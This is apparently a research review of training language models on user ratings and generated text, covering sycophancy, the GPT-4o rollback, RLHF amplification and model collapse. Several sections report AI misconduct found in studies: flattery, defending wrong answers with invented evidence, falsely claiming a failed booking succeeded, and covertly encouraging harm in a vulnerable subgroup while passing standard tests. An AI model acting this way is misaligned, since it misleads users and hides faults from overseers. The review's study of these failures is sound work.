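User ratings are attractive because they are free to the developer and come from the public, whereas InstructGPT learned mostly from the choices of 40 contractors. The main worry is sycophancy, where a model agrees with or flatters users even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice less sound. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls Brendan Canty a musician, then changes its answer to "poet" when the user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Changing the answer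 would have been reasonable if the user had supplied evidence of a mistake.

Sycophancy may also have causes other than ratings. OpenAI has seen a chatbot's memory of a user make it worse in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect.

### Why approval might strengthen faults

The argument against training on ratings has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Users can only rate what they notice.
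2. They sometimes prefer an agreeable or convincing answer to a correct one.
3. Training makes highly rated answers more probable.
4. Therefore training on ratings keeps the faults that users can't see, and strengthens those that come with something users like.

Suppose many people ask a chatbot for a stranger's birthday and can't check the reply. They will approve of right and wrong dates about equally often, so training on their ratings won't favour either. But "I don't know" will disappoint many of them, so the training will teach the model to give a date more often. The model will then give more false dates than before, even though everyone rated honestly.

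In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model on users' reactions to a chatbot. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request.

Ratings can still provide good information. For example, a programmer whose code crashes will notice and may click thumbs-down. Whether ratings improve a model depends on which faults its users can see and how much weight the developer gives the ratings.

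### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, when 500 million people used the service each week. OpenAI's engineers had developed several changes to the model, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. They tested the changes separately and then combined them. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which supplemented the existing training signals.

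OpenAI says that this reward is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because it sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up this way. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' clicks score them 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer wins, 0.90 to 0.82. If another change of the same size raises their share to 40%, the flattering answer wins, 0.84 to 0.80.

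Before the launch, the new version did well in offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare their reactions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

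Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Times account suggests a clearer warning, since three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the good numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

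The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, it said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

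The rollback reduced the problem, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was still sycophantic. They say OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. GPT-5, which replaced it in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

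This episode fits the argument well because users in the A/B test approved of a version that OpenAI withdrew days later, and its measures of approval did not reveal the problem. But it is weak evidence that the thumbs signal alone was responsible, since several things changed at once and neither of OpenAI's statements reports an experiment that changed only that signal. The public complaints also show that many users can recognise flattery when it is extreme, and users can like a single answer without wanting an assistant that always answers that way.

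### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because they varied only the weight on users' approval. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark an answer with a heart, called a Love reaction, and do so for about one answer in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), but the heart score had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

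| Weight on the heart score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The model trained with the heaviest weighting received 28% more hearts but scored 16% lower on helpfulness. It became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also began to end conversations for no reason, and in one case kept saying goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish. People often give a heart as they leave a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye because farewells accompanied approval, although they didn't improve its answers.

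The reward model predicted approval very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But Han and colleagues found it poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably only useful for improving tone and style.

The drop in the helpfulness score doesn't directly measure factual errors, because the score comes from a model of hired annotators' preferences. With the lighter weighting, hearts still rose 9.7%, while helpfulness fell about 4% and the repetitive goodbyes didn't appear. A developer can therefore give users' approval a small weight in training, as long as they also watch other measures that cover the faults that matter.

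### How training amplifies a slight preference

A small bias among raters can become a large one in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when this happens. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of preference training.)

Suppose a user states a false belief in a prompt, such as "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney". Each answer either agrees or doesn't, and p is the share that agree before preference training. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of every answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. β measures how strongly training favours high rewards, and it is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker.

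Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

The denominator is always positive, so if the model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects, agreement grows exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀.

Suppose the model agrees about Sydney in 20% of its answers, all agreeing answers earn the same reward, and so do all corrections. Raters who compare one of each pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time. For a standard reward model, that means a lead of ln(1.5), or about 0.41 points. At β = 1, m₁ is 1.5 times m₀, and the share of agreeing answers rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.1, or 7 percentage points. Stronger training raises it much further:

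| Strength of training (β) | Agreement if 60% of raters prefer agreement | Agreement if 60% prefer correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

Forty per cent of the raters wanted the correction, but at β = 10 the model almost never gives it. In the last column, where raters lean slightly the other way, the same process nearly eliminates sycophancy. Solid knowledge gives some protection, since a model that agreed about Sydney only once in 1,000 answers before training would still agree less than 1% of the time at β = 5.

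When training is strong, average rewards can wrongly predict whether a model will agree with users more often. Suppose a model agrees with the user in 20% of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. Every correction scores 1, while 90% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 4. Corrections have the higher average, 1 against 0.4, and weak training (β = 0.2) lowers agreement to 19%. But stronger training (β = 1) raises it to 37% because the few charming answers score so highly.

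Shapira and colleagues also tested whether real reward models score agreement or correction higher. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic where correction did.

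The theorem assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which no developer has, so it predicts the direction of the change more reliably than the size. It also does not explain why raters would favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

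Raters may also share the user's misconception. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will tend to approve of an answer that agrees, while an independent rater may know better. If so, training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts, such as those collected through thumbs-up buttons, should produce more sycophancy than training on ratings from outsiders. Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture.

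### Wrong answers that convince

An answer can win approval by being persuasive as well as by agreeing with the user. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether preference training makes wrong answers more persuasive in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They paid people to judge answers from two small models before and after this training.

For the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with its argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter their own prompts and vote for the better of two answers. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. The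 researchers didn't have enough human ratings to train on, so they imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points. The middle column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after.

| Task and reward | Answers that people approved | Wrong answers that people accepted | Judgements that were mistaken |
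|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | +23.5 | +7.4 |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | +24.1 | +15.6 |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | +18.3 | +14.4 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. When the reward was based on judgements of arguments, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The reading model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtle reasoning errors. The programming model produced less readable code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed on harder inputs.

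These models had 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time would probably have caught more errors. But someone who clicks thumbs-up in a chat window is unlikely to study the answer for more than three minutes. The experiment is good evidence for what looks like the least certain step in the argument, that training on approval can make hidden faults harder to see as well as leave them in place.

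### A small group of vulnerable users

An average rating can hide harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They started with a small Llama 3 model that behaved well in almost all cases and repeatedly trained it on the clicks.

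In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use and rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in, so it learned to do that.

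The researchers then changed these therapy-like conversations so that most users rewarded sound advice. Only 2% were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the model could identify them from their background. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while still advising the others properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change. Adding safety examples to the training had limited effect. Using an AI judge to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

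Williams and colleagues showed that training can teach a model to single out any users who reward harmful answers, and that a tester posing as a typical user would miss the harmful behavior. They designed their simulated users to reward such answers, so the study doesn't measure how common these users are in reality. Real chatbot users include vulnerable people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though it's unclear from these cases what part training on ratings played.

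Some users may also rate answers dishonestly on purpose, as Williams and colleagues note, and malicious ratings can implant false claims in a model.

### The price of warmth

Training on users' hearts made Meta's model more cheerful. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer tone does harm. They rewrote chatbot answers from real conversations in a warmer style that was meant to keep the same content, then fine-tuned five models on the results, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. They tested all five on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

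The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. When users added a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the gap was 11 points. When users said they were sad but gave no opinion about the answer, it was almost 12.

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, neutral rewrites of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and the task. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest one on the knowledge test. Warm training had left their knowledge in place but made their answers in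 conversation less reliable. A developer who looked only at the standard tests would have missed most of the damage.

Users didn't rate anything in this experiment, so it doesn't directly test training on approval. Together with Meta's results, it suggests how training on approval could cause errors even if no user prefers false answers. Users reward a friendly tone, training makes the model friendlier, and the friendlier model contradicts people less. Han and colleagues didn't measure factual accuracy, so nobody has yet shown the whole chain in one system.

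### Sycophancy before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examines at which stage of training sycophancy first appears, while most of these studies examine how rewards affect an existing model. The researchers used three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. In three tests, they measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how much it agreed with users' opinions, and whether it validated users excessively when giving personal advice.

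Much of the sycophancy existed before preference training. In all nine comparisons, the copies trained only with pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained ones. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The four increases averaged 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine comparisons was about 0.3 points. In OLMo 3, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

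The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. Fine-tuning data and preference data activated it about equally on average in two of the three models, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. For every model, the four datasets that activated the pattern most strongly were fine-tuning datasets. This suggests that developers' choice of example answers deserves at least as much scrutiny as users' preferences.

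This seriously challenges the common claim that preference training creates sycophancy, but is less of a challenge to the claim that training on approval can increase it. In the preference data of all three models, the preferred answers activated the sycophantic pattern more than the rejected ones did. The mixed results also fit the theorem, under which preference training raises sycophancy on some prompts and lowers it on others.

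The findings also don't settle what happened to GPT-4o. The three models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and their developers trained them on curated datasets, while OpenAI added clicks from a live service to the rewards of a much larger model. GPT-4o had already been through preference training, so the question in April 2025 was how much one more update changed it, not where its sycophancy came from. Larger commercial models that had been through preference training also wrote a sizable part of the example answers used to fine-tune the three small models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that sycophancy could have entered the small models that way.

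### What users notice and AI judges miss

One response to biased ratings is to replace users with AI judges, which apply written rules and don't need flattery. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports this kind of supervision. But *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) shows that replacing users would also discard what they know.

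The researchers began with good answers to difficult questions, mostly in programming and mathematics, and had a model insert one error into each. In one example, the model changed an instruction to delete inactive accounts from a database into one to delete all accounts. That model and a smaller one then tried to improve the faulty answers, either on their own or with simulated user feedback that explained the error. The researchers repeated the test with complaints from real conversations. The table shows how often the revised answer fixed the problem.

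| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Inserted errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Even feedback indicating only that something was wrong raised the larger model's success on inserted errors from 86% to 90%. This suggests that thumbs-down buttons may help too, since they provide about the same amount of information.

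The researchers then took the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and had a stronger AI model judge which revision was better. With real complaints, the judge preferred the fixed answer in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. It tended to reward better style over the correction. AI judges can therefore share the weakness they are meant to correct. They also did worse on errors that a similar model couldn't fix without help, where a user's knowledge is most valuable.

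The study tested written complaints given to a model while it revised an answer, not ratings used to change its weights. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training but haven't tested this. The figures for real complaints are also less certain, because the AI model used to check whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with a human annotator. Still, the results are evidence that users' feedback is more than noise. A sentence such as "that command deletes every account" is far more informative than a heart, and a developer who collects both can treat them differently.

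### Correcting sycophancy without causing stubbornness

Shapira and colleagues propose keeping the learned reward but subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the Sydney example it is 0.41 points, equal to the lead raters gave the agreeing answer. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, but people often hint at their beliefs instead of stating them. The developer must also know which beliefs are false, which is easy for capital cities but much harder for claims that users and raters get wrong because few people know the answer.

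Another approach is to train models to keep their answers when users object. Ma and colleagues tried this on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They separately measured unjustified changes, where the model abandons a correct answer because the user objects without giving evidence, and justified changes, where it corrects a wrong answer after the user supplies a relevant note. Before this training, the models' average rates of unjustified change ranged from 17% to 74%.

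Training models to resist pressure often reduced both unjustified and justified changes to their answers. On a fact-checking dataset, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's unjustified changes by 33 percentage points and its justified ones by about 50. Training models both to resist pressure and to change their answers when justified worked better, but each of the four models still had at least one dataset on which the two skills did not improve together. The same internal components seem partly responsible for both kinds of change, which may explain why suppressing one tends to impair the other.

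## Training on users' text and on earlier model output

Besides ratings, people give developers text to train on, including what they type into chatbots and the chatbot output they publish. A model trained on this text can learn its false or abusive parts unless someone removes them first.

### What Tay learned

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours later because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. It's unclear how much Tay learned from users, though people often cite it as the chatbot that users taught to be a bigot.

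Snopes (2016) quotes Tay's official site, which said Tay was built from public data and from material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. The site also promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Users found that Tay would post whatever they wrote after the words "repeat after me", which a program can do without learning anything. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a blog post critical of Microsoft, quotes The Verge, which searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of users' words.

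Some of the other offensive replies weren't copies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler". When another asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered, "It was made up". Tay may have picked this up from users that day or from the public data.

Microsoft's explanations don't establish whether users' messages changed Tay's model or only the conversation it was responding to. The company first told Fortune (2016) that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". A spokesperson then blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and wrote that it had filtered and stress-tested Tay but had made "a critical oversight" for this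 specific attack. It didn't describe the vulnerability. Tay is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a developer trains on users' text, though it is good evidence that a public chatbot attracts people who want it to misbehave.

### Conversations as training data

Developers of today's assistants collect conversations and may train a later model on them. In 2025, the terms of OpenAI and Google let them do this with consumer conversations in ChatGPT and Gemini unless the user changed a setting, and Anthropic introduced a similar arrangement for Claude that autumn. OpenAI and Anthropic excluded business customers' conversations by default. Anthropic also said it would filter out or obscure sensitive data. (Companies revise these terms often, so they may have changed since.)

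A privacy filter of this kind protects the people in the data, but it lets through a false claim that a user typed in good faith.

A saved conversation contains the chatbot's answers as well as the user's messages. Training only on the user's messages doesn't exclude model output, because users paste it into them. People also publish model output on websites that developers later copy. Suppose a chatbot invents a birthday for someone whose real one isn't online, and a user puts the date in a web biography. A model later trained on that page may repeat the date because it was in the training data. Training that model to abstain when unsure wouldn't help much, because the invented date would look as well supported as any other.

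### How rare content disappears

Model collapse is the loss of rare content and variety when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. It can happen even if every model copies its training data perfectly, because each one is trained on only a finite sample.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 statements in a body of human text mentions a certain rare disease. A perfect model of that text mentions the disease equally often. Now draw 1,000 statements from the model and train a second model on them. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

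(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

If the disease is missing from the sample, the second model gives it a probability of zero and never produces text about it, so no later model trained only on that output can learn about it. If the disease is in the sample, it may appear once, twice or four times, and the second model learns that frequency as if it were the true one. Averaged over many chains of models, the frequency stays at one in 1,000, but in any single chain it drifts until it reaches zero or, much more rarely, 100%.

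More common items can lose more occurrences than rare ones before they disappear. The table shows the chance that an item has disappeared if each model trains on 1,000 statements from the previous one.

| Rounds of training | Item starts at 1 in 1,000 | Item starts at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe two further sources of error in real models. A model may be too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. The training procedure may also settle on a poor fit even when a good one exists. Such errors can make a model assign some probability to things that were never in its data, so a chain of models can add false content as well as lose true content.

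If developers generate the text at a low temperature or with top-k sampling, which both favour likely tokens, rare content disappears faster than the table suggests.

### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov and colleagues gave the first widely known demonstration of collapse in language models. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the collection, the model then generated the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and continued for nine generations.

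"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" measured the damage from training each model on the previous model's output, using perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would make the text equally hard to predict, so lower is better. The model trained on the real articles scored 34. Later generations, trained without any of the original data, scored 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled but recognisable sentences about architecture. The ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

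The later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, as the sampling argument predicts. They also produced some text that the first model would almost never have generated, which Shumailov and colleagues interpret as accumulated errors. Penalising repetition didn't help and instead doubled the perplexity.

The same paper provides some early support for the main objection. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, performance declined only slightly. The harsher version also used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so it would have lost rare content unusually fast.

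### Adding generated text instead of replacing human text

In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) object mainly that most of the early studies replaced all the data at every round of training. On the real web, older human text remains as generated text accumulates.

In the toy case, suppose developers keep the original 1,000 human statements and each model adds 1,000 of its own. After nine models, only 10% of the collection is human. But if the original statements mentioned the rare disease, the next model can still learn about it. If they didn't, only new human text can supply that information. With 100 new human statements per round, the chance that at least one mentions the disease is about 10% each time.

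Theory broadly supports the distinction between replacing and accumulating data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reviews proofs that variety shrinks to nothing when generated data replaces the old data, however capable the model, and that training is stable in the long run when generated data is added to the old data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) examines a case closer to the web, where the developer can't treat human and generated data differently. It finds that collapse is avoidable for a repeatedly fitted bell curve, even as the human share of the data shrinks towards zero.

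Training entirely on generated data does not always cause model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) examines several models that learn from one another. A model that learns only from another model's output remains stable if the model it learns from has stable sources. The danger arises when each model in a chain copies the previous one and the chain has no stable source.

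Other results look less reassuring. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which collapse persisted even when researchers mixed human and generated data, and suggests that long-term stability may require fresh human data at every round. Some of this conflict comes from how researchers define collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the model was worse than one trained on real faces, while another team read the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped growing.

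Both descriptions are accurate, because generated data can leave a model permanently worse than it would otherwise have been, even if each new model is no worse than the last. Whether models get worse from one to the next matters more for forecasting where AI is heading, but a user who asks about a rare disease today has reason to care whether generated data has harmed the model they are using.

Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate how long total collapse, when only one item is left, would take in a simple model like the toy case. The expected number of rounds grows in proportion to the amount of data, so with something like a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. But rare items disappear much sooner, as the table shows. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this and expect models to lose some real rare content, though they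 don't know how much or how fast. They consider this loss a more serious worry than the catastrophe described in headlines.

### What filtering can and can't restore

Developers can also check generated text before training on it. Suppose 80% of a model's answers to mathematics problems are right, and a checker accepts 99% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. About 1.2% of the accepted answers are wrong, down from 20%. The next model then trains on more accurate data than the last one produced, so errors needn't build up. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends on the same kind of check.

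The advantage disappears if the checker makes the same mistakes as the model. If a judge approves the invented birthday because it looks plausible, the error stays in the data and may even make up a larger share of it once clumsier answers are removed.

Even a perfect filter can only choose among the answers it receives, so it cannot bring back a rare disease that the model no longer mentions. A filter that rejects anything unusual speeds up this loss. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) cites a finding of this kind, in which filtering against local reference data mainly removed rare types of content.

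Their own experiment shows how easily a tester could miss the loss. They repeatedly retrained an image generator on small mixtures of real and generated pictures of clothing, with random noise added to some of the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, so a developer who counted only the labels would have seen nothing wrong. But the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level, because the noise had pushed other items into the bag category and made the real bags less typical.

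### Which conditions hold on today's web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of pages in the latest web crawl it covers contained text that AI had written or edited. The study analysed 5.1 million pages from crawls between 2019 and August 2026, and corrected for detector errors. The share of such pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

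New web pages contain more AI-generated text than the web as a whole, which also includes everything people wrote earlier. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. The Decoder reports that the researchers used 33 monthly samples of English-language sites to test six common beliefs about how AI text affects the web. They found support for only two, that the range of meanings narrows and that the tone becomes more positive as AI text increases. They found no statistically significant evidence that factual accuracy had declined.

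So human text is still accumulating, as the reassuring theorems require, but its share is falling. Developers have some choice about which text they use. In Visokay and colleagues' estimates, AI text appears on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites but only 11.6% of pages from the most connected ones, such as the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. A developer who favours well-connected sites will take in less AI text, but also less of the rare content found on the pages of small businesses, local organisations and individuals. Developers can also go back to text collected before 2022, which preserves knowledge of older events but contains nothing about 2026.

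*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists known remedies for model collapse, including accumulating human data and keeping its share of the training data high. Human data is already accumulating, but keeping its share high takes deliberate effort because detectors of generated text make mistakes and developers add such text on purpose, as Tülu 3's developers did for most of its fine-tuning examples.

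### Does bias grow?

Sampling can easily miss a group that seldom appears in the data, so model collapse could harm small groups first. A model might also exaggerate the associations it learned and pass them on to models trained on its output. Experiments so far have produced conflicting results on whether this happens.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided evenly among 28 professions. They had the model write new biographies, trained on those, and repeated the process for five rounds. After each round they tested whether the model could identify the right profession from real biographies of men and of women. They squared the difference between the results for men and women in each profession, then averaged the squares into a gap score, where zero means equal treatment.

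The model wrote the biographies in two ways. In the first, it continued the opening 30 tokens of a real biography, so humans had written a little under half of the text. In the second, it was given three real examples and wrote a new biography. The experiments also compared training the same model further each round with starting each round from a fresh copy. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%.

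| | Gap score after five rounds | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only (starting point) | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| Same model continues, real openings | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Same model continues, written from scratch | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Fresh copy each round, real openings | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Fresh copy each round, written from scratch | 18.9 | 37.3% |

The gap widened in three of the four versions. In the fourth, it rose to 18.8 by the second round and then fell. By the end, though, that model was scoring at chance level on MMLU and had become worse at identifying professions overall. The fall is therefore not good news, since a model can score well on a test of equal treatment by doing badly for everyone.

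Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model shows obvious damage. Their first-round results support this, since the gap had already risen to between 15.8 and 17.5 while MMLU accuracy had barely moved. They also report that perplexity improved as bias grew, but they measured it on each round's training data, so the improvement may only mean that the generated biographies had become more predictable. Other measures of bias gave conflicting results for the same model. One score, based on how the model continued real openings, roughly doubled, while the share of sentence pairs in which it preferred the stereotypical version ended slightly below where it began.

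Roe, Sanderson and colleagues found much less growth in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. They gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, contempt for humanity and superstitious optimism, and then trained a fresh copy on each generation's output. A language model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points from the fourth round onwards as amplification.

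The traits mostly persisted or faded. When the models trained on documents, which resembles pretraining on web text, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. When they trained on chat answers, the few increases were fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started with 24 examples and nearly vanished when they started with 26. None of ten reruns with different random choices reproduced the growth. The models that did amplify a trait also tended to become incoherent, and one ended up replying almost entirely in lucky emojis, which a developer would notice.

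Preference training was the exception. When Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained the same model to prefer its latest answers to the original model's, the traits grew reliably and the answers stayed fairly coherent. The effect mostly disappeared when they started each round from the original model. This fits the mathematics of training on approval, where a small, steady preference can become a large one.

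The two studies measured different things and found different results. Roe and colleagues implanted a tone or belief, usually with a small number of examples, and tested whether it became stronger. Proskurina and colleagues measured an existing association that nobody had deliberately put in the model. Roe and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a political bias grew over successive rounds in GPT-2. On this evidence, bias can grow through imitation alone, but whether it does depends on the bias and the training setup.

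### Does factual error grow?

There is less evidence about factual errors. The fall in MMLU accuracy comes closest to a direct measure here, but it is a rough one. The test covers science, law and medicine, whereas the model trained only on biographies, so some of the loss may be ordinary forgetting. Training on the human-written biographies had already lowered accuracy from 44.4% to 42.1%.

When each round of training started from a fresh copy of the model, accuracy on MMLU fell by 3 to 5 percentage points over five rounds, compared with 10 to 18 when the same model continued. The smaller decline gives a better idea of the effect of generated text itself, because damage from repeated training can't build up in the weights. MMLU is multiple choice, with four options per question, so the result doesn't show how often a model would make up a fact such as a birthday.

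### Outside the laboratory

These studies all found compounding in experiments on small datasets, mostly with small models. None shows that generated text in training data makes bias or factual error grow from one generation of deployed models to the next.

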